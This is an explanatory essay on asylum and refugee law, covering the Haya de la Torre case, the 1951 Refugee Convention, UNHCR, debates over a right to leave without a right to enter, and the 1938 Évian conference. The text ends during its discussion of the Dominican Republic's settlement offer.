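# Asylum, non-refoulement and the need for more than one sovereign

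## Refugees, asylum and sovereignty: the basic terms

Asylum is protection, with permission to stay, that one authority gives to a person fleeing another. The authorities are nearly always states, so most asylum law concerns what one government may or must do for people fleeing another. In everyday speech a refugee is anyone who has fled, but in law a refugee is a person outside their own country who cannot safely return because of a well-founded fear of persecution.

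### One fugitive and two governments

On 3 October 1948 a military rebellion broke out in Peru. The government suppressed it within the day and outlawed a political party, the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, which it accused of organising the rebellion. A magistrate ordered the arrest of the party's leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, but investigators could not find him. A few weeks after the rebellion a military junta seized power. On the evening of 3 January 1949 Haya de la Torre asked for asylum at the Colombian embassy in Lima. The next day the ambassador wrote to the Peruvian foreign minister to request a safe-conduct so that Haya de la Torre could leave the country. Ten days later he wrote again to say that Colombia had classified him as a political refugee. Peru did not accept this. The two governments exchanged letters until August, then agreed to take the dispute to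 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states.

Haya de la Torre's case illustrates most of the basic terms. *Sovereignty* is final authority, subject to no higher government, and a state's *territory* is the area in which it holds that authority. *Refugees and the International Sovereign State System* (Orchard 2005) starts from Max Weber's definition, which links the two: a state successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". *Jurisdiction* is the power to apply law to particular people, for instance by summoning, trying and punishing them. *Nationality* is the legal tie between a person and a state, and it normally brings a claim to that state's protection. Haya de la Torre was a Peruvian national wanted by a Peruvian magistrate, and the Colombian embassy where he took refuge stood on Peruvian territory.

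In the *Asylum Case* (1950), the International Court of Justice gave great weight to the fugitive's location, even where the man, the charge and the protector are the same. It distinguished two situations that Colombia's lawyers had treated as one. A fugitive who has crossed the border is outside the territory of the state that wants him. If the state he has reached declines to extradite him (formally surrender him for trial), it is exercising its own sovereignty in the normal way and does not infringe any other state's. A fugitive in an embassy is still inside the territory of the state that wants him. Sheltering him there removes him from that state's jurisdiction, and the Court held that such an intrusion should not be recognised unless a specific legal basis is established in each case.

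Colombia had also claimed the right to decide, for both governments and with final effect, that the offence was political. The International Court of Justice rejected this claim because the two states had an equal say in classifying the offence. According to the case summary *The Colombian-Peruvian Asylum case*, the judges accepted that military rebellion was not in itself a common crime, but held by ten votes to six that the asylum had not met the conditions in the treaties. In the court's *Haya de la Torre Case* (1951), decided the following June, the judges held that the regional asylum treaty did not require the surrender of a political offender to the local authorities, so Colombia did not have to give the fugitive up even though it had sheltered him irregularly.

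The Colombian government called Haya de la Torre a refugee, but under the definition most states now use, he was not one while he stayed in the embassy, because he was still in Peru. That definition comes from the 1951 Convention relating to the Status of Refugees, reprinted in *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees* by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). It covers a person who is outside the country of their nationality, has good reason to fear persecution there because of their political opinions, race, religion, nationality or membership of a particular social group, and cannot or, because of that fear, will not rely on their own country's protection. Someone with two nationalities must meet this test for both countries, since protection from either would be enough.

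A *stateless* person has no nationality, so the Convention's test is applied to the country where they used to live. Not all stateless people are refugees, since a stateless person may live undisturbed in the town where they were born. Most refugees still have a nationality, though it is no longer of use to them. The Rohingya of Myanmar are the largest group of people who are both stateless and refugees. Of the 1.8 million stateless Rohingya counted in UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), about 1.2 million were living as refugees in Bangladesh.

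### Granting asylum, claiming it, and not being sent back

"The right of asylum" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them without noticing. These meanings are easier to tell apart if we suppose that Haya de la Torre had reached Bogotá and that today's law applied.

Colombia would have the right to let the fugitive stay. This right, which belongs to the state, is the oldest of the three ideas. Peru could complain, but it could not claim that Colombia had violated its sovereignty. The right does not entitle the fugitive to stay, because Colombia may also refuse him.

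Whether Haya de la Torre himself would have a claim to asylum is less clear. He could certainly ask. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, recognises a right to seek asylum from persecution, and UNHCR's *Note on international protection* (2026) speaks of a right "to seek and enjoy" it. Neither phrase names a government that has to grant it. The diplomats who adopted the 1951 Convention dealt with the point in an attached recommendation that governments "continue to receive refugees in their territories", and a recommendation binds nobody. (National law can promise more than the treaties do.)

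Colombia could not send him to Lima. *Non-refoulement* is the duty not to send a person to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar serious harm. States that join the Convention may not opt out of this duty, and *75 years on, the Refugee Convention Remains a Lifeline for Millions* (Elizabeth Tan, 2026) describes it as customary law, which binds even states that never signed the Convention. Tan directs international protection at UNHCR and so has a stake in the question, but the states party to the Convention said much the same in a joint declaration in 2001.

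The duty of non-refoulement is narrower than asylum. It rules out only certain destinations, so Colombia could meet it by sending Haya de la Torre to a third country, provided he would be safe there. UNHCR accepts that such transfers can be lawful, but says governments often fail to meet the conditions. The duty helps only people who have managed to arrive. For them, it often has the same effect as a right to stay, because a government that may not return someone, and can find nowhere else to send them, has to keep them.

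### From a ruler's favour to a treaty

For most of its history, asylum was a favour that rulers granted when it suited them. Orchard dates the first recognisable system to 1685, when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected the Huguenots, France's Protestants. Other countries took in those who fled. Orchard calls this system laissez-faire. Rulers tacitly understood that they could accept one another's fugitives, but they owed the fugitives nothing and had no agreed definition of a refugee beyond distinguishing refugees from ordinary migrants.

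Self-interest also gave states a reason to admit refugees. Orchard quotes John Hall and John Ikenberry, who argue that countries gained by receiving Spain's Jews and France's Huguenots, and that the possibility of escape limited arbitrary government over the long run. The gain to the receiving countries is easy to believe, but the effect on arbitrary rule is harder to establish because the expulsions went ahead anyway. Orchard also presents his paper as a preliminary draft.

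This arrangement lasted, on and off, until the First World War. After the war, travellers needed passports from their governments, and refugees, by definition, could not go to their governments for them. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the first international Commissioner for Refugees, devised an identity document for refugees, the "Nansen passport", which states came to accept widely. Several agreements followed between 1926 and 1939, each covering particular groups. People outside those groups had no status, however much danger they were in. When governments met at Évian in 1938 to discuss Jews fleeing Nazi rule, the agreements then in force were the law on refugees, and they did not oblige any of those governments to open its borders.

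The present system dates from July 1951, when delegates of twenty-six states met in Geneva. Less than three weeks earlier, the International Court of Justice had ruled that Colombia need not surrender Haya de la Torre. Colombia sent a delegate but Peru did not. Most of the other delegates came from Europe and the Americas. No government from sub-Saharan Africa took part, and the only one from Asia east of Iraq was Iran, which sent an observer. On 25 July the delegates adopted the Refugee Convention by 24 votes to none. It replaced the old lists with a single definition based on what each person has reason to fear.

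The definition had two restrictions. First, a person's flight had to result from "events occurring before 1 January 1951", so somebody who fled a dictatorship that took power in 1960 was not covered. Second, each government chose, on joining, whether this meant "events occurring in Europe" or "events occurring in Europe or elsewhere". The usual summary, which appears in UNHCR's introductory note, is therefore slightly wrong to describe the original treaty as limited to events in Europe.

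Governments removed the Convention's 1951 date limit in a second treaty, the 1967 Protocol. States that join the Protocol apply the Convention's rules without limits of date or place, except that states which had already limited them to events in Europe could keep that restriction, and a very few still do. A state may join either treaty without the other, so the usual count includes states party to one or both. UNHCR puts that number at 149 in 2026, over three-quarters of the UN's members, up from 147 in December 2010.

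Refugee status under these treaties substitutes for the protection of a person's own state, and it can end. It stops when a refugee acquires a new nationality and enjoys that country's protection, or when the danger at home has passed and they can no longer reasonably refuse to go back. Some people never qualify, among them anyone whom there are serious reasons to suspect of war crimes or of a serious non-political crime committed before they arrived. (Here the question Peru and Colombia fought over, whether an offence is political, comes back in another form.)

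The Convention also provides a successor to the Nansen passport, a travel document that states issue to refugees living lawfully in their territory. The issuing state promises to readmit the holder while the document is valid, though in exceptional cases it can set a shorter period for return. Other states recognise the document as genuine but apply their own rules on whom to admit. The holder cannot call on the issuing state's consulates for help abroad.

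### An agency without territory

UNHCR is slightly older than the Convention. The UN General Assembly's *Statute of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (1950) gave it the tasks of protecting refugees and helping governments find permanent solutions for them, through voluntary return or assimilation in a new country. The Assembly did not expect the job to last. It elected the first High Commissioner for three years and planned to review whether the office should continue past 1953.

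The agency does a lot of work that looks like a government's. It registers refugees, supervises how states apply the Convention, and decides individual claims itself in countries with no fair and efficient asylum system. It decided claims in 42 countries in 2025, down from 51 the year before, as its money and staff shrank. But its Statute gives it the task of "promoting the admission of refugees" to the territories of states, not the power to admit them. Even its presence in a country depends on consent, since the High Commissioner may appoint a representative only where the country sees the need for one and its government approves the person.

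Under UNHCR's Statute, the UN's regular budget pays for administration and voluntary contributions pay for the rest. According to Tan, by the end of June UNHCR had received 31 per cent of the funding it needed for 2026.

So UNHCR mostly works by persuasion. Its *Global Report 2025* (2026) gives an example from Jordan, where staff secured the release of some refugees and got officials to cancel the deportation orders of others. This help matters a great deal to the people concerned, but a government can refuse similar requests in the future.

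Resettlement moves refugees from the country where they first found shelter to another state that agrees to take them. UNHCR has no territory of its own, so it depends on states to offer places. It estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025, and it put forward 35,000 of them to governments, a little over 1%. Arrivals through resettlement and private sponsorship together fell from 188,800 in 2024 to 81,800 in 2025, largely because the United States and other major resettlement countries admitted fewer people.

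### How many people, and where

At the end of June 2026 the world had 41.7 million refugees, according to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance*, which the agency updated in November and still treats as preliminary. The total is broader than the Convention's definition because it includes 7.2 million people whom UNHCR lists as "other people in need of international protection" and 6 million Palestine refugees, who come under a separate UN agency, UNRWA. Another 8.6 million asylum-seekers were waiting for a decision on their claims. About 4.7 million people were recorded as stateless, which is almost certainly an undercount because many stateless people appear in no official register.

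At the end of 2025, low- and middle-income countries hosted 71 per cent of refugees and others in need of protection. The share was 68 per cent six months earlier, but that count left several countries, including Ethiopia, without an income classification. The imbalance is probably due mainly to distance, since 65 per cent of these people were living in a country next to their own. Colombia was the largest host, with 2.8 million, followed by Germany, Türkiye, Uganda, Iran and Chad.

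All of these people had crossed a border. Another 69.4 million, the majority of the world's 118.2 million forcibly displaced people, had fled conflict or violence but were still inside their own countries. They are not legally refugees and have none of the formal protections that refugees have.

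## A right to leave without a right to enter

A person fleeing a country must also enter another, but international law protects the right to leave much more than the right to enter. Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, "including his own", and to return to their own. Article 14 gives everyone the right "to seek and to enjoy in other countries asylum from persecution", except people whose prosecution genuinely arises from non-political crimes or from acts contrary to the purposes of the United Nations. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty adopted in 1966, makes the right to leave binding on the states that join. Article 12 also forbids states to arbitrarily bar people from entering their own country, but the Covenant has no article on asylum.

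Governments may restrict departure by law where this is necessary for national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. They can therefore stop a convicted prisoner or someone in quarantine from leaving. Governments have to justify these restrictions, but they seldom have to justify refusing entry to a foreigner. People have a general right to enter only their own country, which for a refugee is the country they are fleeing.

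### How "be granted" became "enjoy"

The first draft of the Declaration went further. In December 1947 a working group of the UN Commission on Human Rights wrote that everyone should have the right to "seek and be granted asylum from persecution". The Commission kept "be granted" when it revised the draft the following summer, as the Secretary-General recounted in the United Nations' *Right of Asylum* (1949).

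The draft then went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which met in Paris in November 1948. The committee had just approved the right to leave. According to the minutes in the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the Soviet delegate, Pavlov, said that an interpreting mistake had kept him from voting against it. He protested that the right to leave ignored each state's right to regulate departures at its frontiers.

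René Cassin, the French delegate, had a different worry about asylum. Every other right the committee had discussed so far placed a duty on the society in which the person lived. Asylum was international, so the article needed to specify who had to provide it, and the draft did not. Cassin proposed giving this duty to the United Nations, acting in concert with the countries concerned.

Britain's delegate, Mrs Corbet, rejected both the draft and Cassin's remedy. She read the draft as letting any persecuted person demand admission to the country of their choice, and said that no foreigner could claim entry to a state unless a treaty gave them that right. Britain had sheltered Garibaldi, Mazzini, Kossuth, Marx and Lenin without ever being obliged to. She saw asylum as a right of states, which could shelter a fugitive and refuse to extradite them. She proposed new wording and explained that "to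 enjoy" asylum in it meant to receive this protection.

The United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Second Meeting* (1948) records the committee's votes the next day. The delegates accepted a Saudi proposal to delete "and be granted" by 18 votes to 14, with 8 abstentions. Pavlov then tried to insert "to receive" into the British text, since he saw no point in guaranteeing the enjoyment of asylum without a right to obtain it. The chairman, Charles Malik of Lebanon, ruled that the committee had already decided the matter. The British wording passed by 30 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. A Franco-Brazilian amendment that would have given the UN some responsibility for asylum failed by 24 votes to 12.

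The committee was less united than the lopsided vote for "enjoy" suggests. Uruguay, the Netherlands and Pakistan had opposed the Saudi deletion, and voted for the British text only because it improved on what was left. Haiti's delegate, Saint-Lot, liked the text because it did not oblige states to grant asylum, an obligation he thought contrary to international law. Cassin abstained. He later voted for the finished article because he wanted the Declaration to contain something on asylum, but he called it a mistake to recognise a right to seek asylum without either obliging states to grant it or invoking the UN's support.

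The delegates also voted 19 to 12 against wording from Uruguay and Mexico that would have let each country read the article as covering its embassies. Two months later, Haya de la Torre took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima.

If two of the eighteen delegations had switched sides, the vote on "be granted" would have been a tie. But a different result probably would not have given refugees a right to asylum, because the Declaration was not binding, and governments were no more willing to accept such a right when they considered a binding commitment.

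### Why no treaty followed

The Commission on Human Rights later discussed a binding duty to grant asylum. According to the United Nations minutes of one debate, a delegate presenting the British government's view argued that it would be too much to expect states to "sign a blank cheque for the future". In 1967 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Declaration on Territorial Asylum. Territorial asylum is asylum within a state's borders rather than in its embassies. The declaration described it as something that a state grants "in the exercise of its sovereignty" and that other states should respect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Territorial Asylum* points out that this gave states a right to grant asylum but gave individuals no right to receive it.

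UNHCR then pressed for a treaty, and governments met in Geneva in January and February 1977 to negotiate one. They failed to agree on a text. According to a later United Nations study, states were so intent on guarding their sovereign prerogatives that any tangible result might have been a step backwards for the individual. They were readier to widen the duty of non-refoulement than to accept a right to asylum, which suggests that what they objected to was losing control over admission. (Regional treaties in the Americas and Africa do speak of a right to be granted or to obtain asylum, but they tie it to each country's own laws.)

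### Who owes what to whom

Under the resulting law, the state a person is in owes them a duty to let them leave, subject to the exceptions above. The state of their nationality owes them a duty to let them in, but no other particular state does.

Marques Pedro and Mindus (2021), in *A Right to Leave but No Right to Enter Elsewhere?*, identify some limits on a state's freedom to refuse entry. A state that comes into contact with a person who fears persecution must assess their claim and may not push them back into danger. States also have duties towards the families of people already living there. But the duties to refugees begin on contact and do not include helping anyone make contact. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom they quote, defends the arrangement. He finds it obvious who must respect a person's right to emigrate, but "quite unclear" that all other communities have a matching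 duty to take the person in.

Marques Pedro and Mindus describe the case of Hassan Al Kontar, a Syrian who was working in the United Arab Emirates when war broke out at home. His work permit and passport expired, and he would not go back for fear that the army would draft him. The Emirates sent him to Malaysia, one of the few countries that admitted Syrians without a visa. Officials there gave him a three-month tourist visa but did not let him leave the airport. Airlines refused to board him because of his nationality. He eventually reached Cambodia, which refused him entry and returned him to Kuala Lumpur, where he slept under a stairwell. He had spent at least 100 days in the airport when Malaysian police arrested him. They detained him for 58 days before Canada, where volunteers had taken up his case, admitted him in November 2018. Until then, any government he approached could refuse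 him on the grounds that he was free to go somewhere else.

Marques Pedro and Mindus think that people disagree about such cases partly because they describe the action differently. To one side, migration is a single movement of a body across a line, so permission for half of it is absurd. The other side counts two legal events, an exit that one state registers and an entry that only another state can register, and sees no reason why a right to the first should bring a right to the second. (In a dissertation, *The Human Right to Leave*, Marques Pedro argues that the law already contains a symmetry of sorts, though not the one most scholars look for.)

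### The argument that the asymmetry is incoherent

In *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry*, the political theorist Rainer Bauböck (2006) imagines a person in a room with several double doors, each leading to an adjacent room with its own guard. The guard of the person's own room has orders to hand over a key that unlocks every door on that side. The person is still a prisoner if the other guards keep the doors on their side locked.

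The philosopher Phillip Cole (2006), in *Towards a Symmetrical World*, argues that a universal right to leave therefore requires a universal right to enter. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A right to emigrate has to be a right to cross a border, or it is no right at all.
2. Crossing a border means leaving one state and arriving in another.
3. Either state can prevent the crossing, the first by keeping the person in and the second by keeping them out.
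4. A right to do something puts a duty of non-interference on anyone in a position to prevent it.
5. So a person with a right to emigrate holds it against both states, and it is incoherent to grant everyone a right to leave while letting states exclude whom they like.

The second premise would fail if there were large stretches of habitable land that no state claimed, because people could then leave one country without asking another for anything.

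An obvious reply to the fourth premise is that letting someone out only requires standing aside, whereas letting someone in is a positive act. Cole answers that this assumes closed borders are normal. If open borders are normal, a state acts when it closes them. Cole's answer seems right about physical movement, since closing a border requires building and staffing a fence. It is less convincing about the welfare and voting rights that newcomers may later claim.

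The bigger gap is between the fourth step and the fifth. A person who wants to leave needs only one state to admit her, so the argument shows that states may not *all* refuse her, not that each of them must admit her. Cole replies that a real immigrant applies to one particular state. That is true, but it does not explain why that state must admit her. Bauböck draws the weaker conclusion that freedom to leave requires at least one other state to be open to her.

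Cole's second argument is that the case for controlling entry should apply equally to exit. Governments defend immigration control by pointing to the damage a sudden mass influx could do. A sudden mass exodus could also do great damage, and some poor countries are already losing doctors and nurses to rich ones. If the risk of harm entitles a state to refuse people entry, it should also entitle a state to stop them from leaving. Some people once accepted that conclusion. Cole quotes Richard Mayo-Smith, who wrote in 1890 that freedom of migration was "simply a privilege granted by the state".

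Cole would rather hold restrictions on entry to the standard that already governs restrictions on exit. States could still close their borders, but only by law, in proportion to a serious threat, and when no less intrusive measure would work. International law would define what counted as a serious threat. On the reading of the Covenant that Cole adopts, containing a dangerous epidemic would probably justify stopping people from leaving, but a shortage of nurses would not.

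Refugees would benefit from this scheme because they could enter as anyone else could, without first proving that they faced persecution. The emergency exception puts this at risk, because governments are most likely to invoke it when many people are fleeing at once. Cole would guard against this by taking the decision about whether it applies away from the government concerned, which is more than states were willing to accept in 1977.

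### The defence: self-government and the right to marry

The best-known defenders of the asymmetry are Michael Walzer, David Miller and Christopher Wellman. Javier Hidalgo, who rejects their argument, summarizes its common form in *Self-determination, immigration restrictions, and the problem of compatriot deportation* (2014). They argue that legitimate states have a right to govern themselves, which includes controlling who the "self" is, that is, who may become a member. A state that may control membership may restrict immigration, so legitimate states may do so.

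The three develop this idea differently. Walzer wants to protect "communities of character", whose members share a sense of their common life, and writes that "admission and exclusion are at the core of communal independence". Miller emphasises that newcomers affect a country's future choices, such as how it balances economic growth against the environment. Wellman appeals to freedom of association, which for him includes the freedom not to associate.

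On any of these views, exit and entry are different. A club wrongs its members if it stops them from resigning, but it usually doesn't wrong an applicant by turning them down. Defenders make the same point with marriage. A state that forbids someone to marry violates their right to marry, but nobody violates that right if everyone they propose to says no, because it never obliged anyone to accept. Wellman also uses marriage to argue for the right to leave. According to Daniel Sharp's *The Right to Emigrate* (2023), Wellman compares a state that keeps its citizens in to a husband who forces his wife to stay.

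The comparison with marriage is persuasive for someone who has a tolerable place to stay, but it does not fit a refugee. A person whom nobody will marry can live unmarried, and a woman can divorce her husband without finding another. There is nowhere to live outside every state, so a refugee whom every other state refuses must stay with, or return to, the government that is persecuting her. For her, being refused entry elsewhere has the same effect as being forbidden to leave.

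Bauböck accepts much of the defence but makes an exception here. He argues that a state, unlike a chess club, has a duty to take in people whom another state has treated badly, because only states can effectively protect basic rights. He imagines a person who leaves one guarded room and knocks at the next, and considers five answers they might give when its guard asks why. They might be joining a spouse, offering useful skills or hoping for a nicer room, but the answer with the greatest moral force is that the guard they have escaped is a notorious criminal who may kill them.

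Sarah Fine's objection, which Sharp recounts, also matters a great deal for refugees. A yoga group that meets in Central Park may refuse new members, but it may not ban them from the park. Freedom of association gives people control over membership, but they need a further argument to justify control over territory. A refugee at the border is asking first to enter the territory. Even if citizens may choose their future fellow citizens, it does not follow that they may refuse her a safe place to stay.

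Hidalgo objects that the argument would also justify expelling citizens. Suppose a majority of Americans want to deport Leticia, a poor factory worker with unfamiliar customs who is a citizen of both the United States and Mexico. If self-determination includes control over who the "self" is, it is hard to see why they may refuse a foreigner like her but not expel her. Most people think expelling her would be plainly unjust, because it would cut her off from her friends, work and home. Hidalgo points out that immigration restrictions also keep people from friends and work. But they do not usually take away an existing home, and a defender of the argument could rely heavily on that difference.

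The defence is strongest for very large movements of people. Bauböck imagines two democracies, A and B. Within a short time, more than half of A's people move to B, where they become the majority. A may suffer badly, but those who remain can still govern themselves. B has to choose between denying the newcomers citizenship, so that a minority rules, and letting them outvote the people who were there before. This is a good answer to Cole's claim that mass exit and mass entry are on a par. But it justifies limits only when arrivals are very large and very fast, so it gives a government no reason to turn away a single family. Bauböck cites Michael Dummett's view that a government should have clear evidence of such arrivals before it acts.

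### Sharp's argument from equality

Sharp takes a position between these two. He starts by asking what the right to leave is for. Protecting people from persecution is part of the answer, but it cannot explain why Norway would wrong its citizens by forbidding them to emigrate. The value of free movement explains more, though not everything. Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then bans emigration. Canadians could travel more widely than before, but in one respect the ban would seem just as bad as one imposed before the annexation.

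Sharp thinks an account of people's relationship to the state that rules them is missing. He is a relational egalitarian, which means he objects to social relations in which some people stand as superiors over others. Officials have great power over citizens, and citizens can hardly avoid it. Democracy makes this less objectionable, but elected representatives still have far more power than the people who vote for them. People who emigrate escape most of their government's power. Those who stay also benefit from being able to leave, just as an unequal marriage is less oppressive where divorce is easy.

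Sharp derives a right to immigrate from this. Permission to leave does not help people escape a government's power if they have nowhere to go, so they need a real option to enter some other state. He argues that this burden falls on other states because they are already involved. He compares them to the slave catchers of the American South, who owned nobody but helped make the masters' power inescapable by returning people who ran away. States that exclude people and send them back similarly help to keep them under their rulers. He offers a weaker claim for readers who find this too strong, that exclusion foreseeably contributes to these people's subordination.

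He concludes that everyone has a right to at least one decent destination (an offer from North Korea would not count), but not to the country of their choice. He thinks open borders would serve equality best, but is not sure that equality requires them.

Sharp rejects the objection that an emigrant only exchanges one state's power for another's. He replies that some states are much less oppressive than others, and that being tied to one particular ruler is itself a harm. He thinks this gives some reason to prefer many states to a world state, though he allows that a world state's benefits might outweigh that reason.

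Refugees hardly need the appeal to equality, since persecution is reason enough to let them leave. Sharp's account of why other states are responsible helps them more. The slave-catcher comparison may seem exaggerated when a government refuses entry to a Norwegian who simply wants a change, but it is much less so when border guards return a dissident.

### A duty that all states owe together

Bauböck's open room and Sharp's decent destination both imply that somebody has to admit the refugee, but neither settles who. One solution is that states owe admission jointly. Cassin proposed something like this in 1948. The non-binding recommendation attached to the 1951 Convention, quoted by UNHCR, also asked governments to "act in concert in a true spirit of international co-operation". Sharp argues for a collective duty to set up a fair global migration system.

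A joint duty can be real and still go unmet. Suppose ten states together owe refuge to a thousand people, and no rule divides the people among them. A woman applies to each state in turn, and each turns her down, pointing out that nine others could take her. The ten have failed her together, but she cannot name one that broke its own duty to her. A court could not help her much, because it would need a particular government to order to admit her. Seyla Benhabib, whom Marques Pedro and Mindus quote, makes this complaint about the cross-border rights in the Universal Declaration, which have "no specific addressees".

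Each state also has an incentive to wait for the others, because the one that admits the woman bears the costs and the other nine avoid them. When many governments wait at once, as they did in 1938, people can be left with nowhere to go.

The remedy is to assign the duty to particular states. Bauböck suggests considering which state is nearest, which helped cause the crisis, which is wealthy, and where the refugee has family or cultural ties. He says these factors can often identify the responsible state. They can also conflict. Bangladesh is the nearest state for many Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, for example, but wealthier states could more easily support them. Sharp mentions a system in which migrants and states would rank one another and a central process would match them. Until such a system exists, he says, states must admit substantially more people than they do now, perhaps giving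 priority to the most urgent claims. This demand is reasonable, but it is so vague that any government could say it has already done its part.

In practice, non-refoulement is the nearest thing to a rule for assigning refugees to states, because it binds whichever state a refugee reaches. It identifies one government without any negotiation over shares. But a government can avoid this duty by using visas and border controls to keep refugees from arriving.

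## The Évian conference of 1938

Whether someone could escape Nazi Germany depended largely on other countries' visas and quotas. Until 1941 the German government was trying to drive its Jews out, so most could leave if another country would admit them, but no country had to. In July 1938 delegates from thirty-two countries met at Évian-les-Bains, France, to discuss where Germany's Jews might go.

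### Germany and Austria after the annexation

About 525,000 Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power in January 1933. Officials enacted at least 135 anti-Jewish laws and ordinances over the next five years, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teachers. Most Jews stayed at first. The historian Paul Bartrop explains in *The Evian Conference of 1938 and the Jewish Refugee Crisis* (2018) that they saw Germany as their legitimate homeland and that almost 100,000 had served in its army in the First World War.

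In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria, which brought another 185,000 Jews under Nazi rule. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Emigration and the Evian Conference*, the public cruelty that followed persuaded many Jews in both countries that they should emigrate.

The Nazis demanded that Jews emigrate but made it hard for them to leave. According to Dijana Roscic's *No support for Jews fleeing Nazi Germany at Evian conference* (2026), emigrants had to show a visa or a travel ticket before they could go, and officials first confiscated almost all their property and savings. The regime profited from the plunder and expected that penniless refugees would be a burden wherever they arrived and would stir up resentment there.

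Other governments saw the refugees coming and tightened their entry rules. The Netherlands strengthened its border controls and France stopped issuing entry visas to holders of Austrian passports, according to the Polish history website Przystanek Historia. The United States already had annual quotas for each country of origin, which Congress had set in 1924. Chaim Weizmann, the president of the World Zionist Organization, had told a British commission in 1936 that for Europe's Jews the world was divided into "places where they cannot live and places where they cannot enter".

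### An invitation with conditions

President Franklin Roosevelt proposed the conference less than two weeks after the annexation. His invitation, made public on 24 March in *State Department Release on Help for German Refugees* (Roosevelt, 1938), referred to "urgency" and to averting widespread human suffering. It promised that no country would have to take more immigrants than its existing laws allowed, and left private organisations to pay for the emigration. It mentioned "political refugees" but not Jews.

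The British and American governments then agreed privately that neither would mention the places the other could most easily have offered refugees. Britain governed Palestine under a League of Nations mandate, and many Jews hoped to settle there. Roscic reports that the Americans promised not to raise Palestine as a possible refuge, and that the British promised in return not to mention that the United States was leaving its immigration quotas unfilled.

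Germany was not invited to the conference. Italy refused to come, and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia sent no one, according to the Mémorial de la Shoah's *Evian, Munich and their cons*. Poland and Romania sent observers, and Roscic says that both asked Western countries to take in the Jewish populations of Poland and Romania. Poland alone had more than three million Jews, so a government considering a generous offer to Germany's Jews had reason to think that Jews from other countries would later need one too.

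### What the delegates said and offered

The American delegate, Myron Taylor, was a businessman and friend of Roosevelt. He told the conference that governments "must act, and act promptly and effectively" (quoted in Lernen aus der Geschichte). He offered to admit the full quota for Germany and Austria, 27,370 people a year, for five years. This required no new law, but it was still a concession, because American consuls had left much of the quota unused since 1933. About 300,000 applicants were then on waiting lists for American visas, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching website (*Verbatim Report of the First Meeting of the Evian Intergovernmental Committee Conference*, 1938). Five full years of the quota would have admitted about 137,000 people, fewer than half the number waiting.

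The United States kept Taylor's promise for two years. It filled the quota in the year to June 1939, for the first time since Hitler came to power, and nearly filled it the following year. Admissions then fell, as the war closed routes out of Europe and American officials, afraid of spies, made visas harder to get.

Lord Winterton, for Britain, praised his country's tradition of asylum and said that refugees had enriched British life. But he said Britain was "not a country of immigration", was fully populated and had too much unemployment, so it could apply the tradition only "within narrow limits". On the last day he himself broke the silence on Palestine, to rule it out. According to the archive summary in EHRI's *Intergovernmental Committee. Evian Conference* (1938), he said that the country was small and that the terms of the mandate and the local situation prevented Britain from opening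 it completely. He reported instead that Britain was investigating the possibility of a small settlement in Kenya.

France's delegate, Henry Bérenger, said that his country had reached "the extreme point of saturation". France had already taken in many refugees, so he had a better excuse than most delegates. Bérenger also held that only the "joint and collective action" of the world's governments could finally solve the problem. René Cassin took a similar view in 1948, but at Évian it also gave each government a reason to wait.

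Thomas White of Australia was blunter. The British educational project 70 Voices quotes him from the official record: "as we have no real racial problem, we are not desirous of importing one". Canada would consider only experienced farmers with their own capital. Its prime minister, Mackenzie King, did not attend, but Facing History and Ourselves' *The Evian Conference* quotes his diary from around that time, in which he saw nothing to gain "by creating an internal problem in an effort to meet an international one". The Netherlands and Switzerland wanted to issue only transit visas, which let people pass through to another country.

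The Dominican Republic made the only offer on a scale that matched the crisis. Historians often write that it was the only country that offered to take more refugees, which is nearly right. However, on 9 July an American newspaper announced offers from Mexico and Peru as well as the Dominican Republic, under the headline *Three Nations Offer Haven to Refugees* (1938). Roscic lists Mexico and Colombia among a few Latin American countries that promised to take several hundred people a year.

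One of the conference's sub-committees reported that the countries bordering Germany could not be expected to take many more refugees until some of those already there had moved on. It added that the "impoverished condition" of many refugees was a major obstacle to settling them elsewhere (reprinted in Lernen aus der Geschichte). The German government had created that obstacle by robbing them, but the delegates had already agreed not to spend public money on removing it.

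### A hundred thousand places and about 800 settlers

The Dominican dictator, Rafael Trujillo, had damaged his reputation the previous year, when his forces massacred thousands of Black Haitians. He offered so many places because he wanted to repair it and to bring white settlers into the country.

The Dominican Republic's offer of 100,000 places was to be filled gradually. In October 1939 its envoy in Washington, Andrés Pastoriza, set out his government's position in a letter to James Rosenberg, who was organising the settlement. According to JTA's *Text of the Dominican Republic's Refugee Offer* (1939), the refugees would arrive over as many years as it took to establish them soundly. The organisers would select a first group of about five hundred families for their fitness for farming and related work. Pastoriza expected desperate appeals to admit more refugees once the work began, and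 said his government could meet these appeals "only in due time".

The government signed an agreement on these lines with Rosenberg's association on 30 January 1940. The United Nations' *Statement by the Delegation of the Dominican Republic* (1946) sets out its terms, which were generous to those admitted. Settlers would have religious freedom, equal civil rights and a path to citizenship, and would pay no entry taxes. The association would choose them, subject to the government's approval, and would pay their travel and living costs until they could support themselves. After the first five hundred families, the two sides would agree how many more to admit, up to 100,000. The government could therefore admit far fewer than 100,000 without breaking the agreement.

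The published terms of the Dominican offer put heavy costs on the association but include no payment to the government for admitting people. They do not support the claim in Yad Vashem's *Evian Conference*, an encyclopaedia entry from Israel's Holocaust memorial, that the Dominicans made their offer "in exchange for huge amounts of money".

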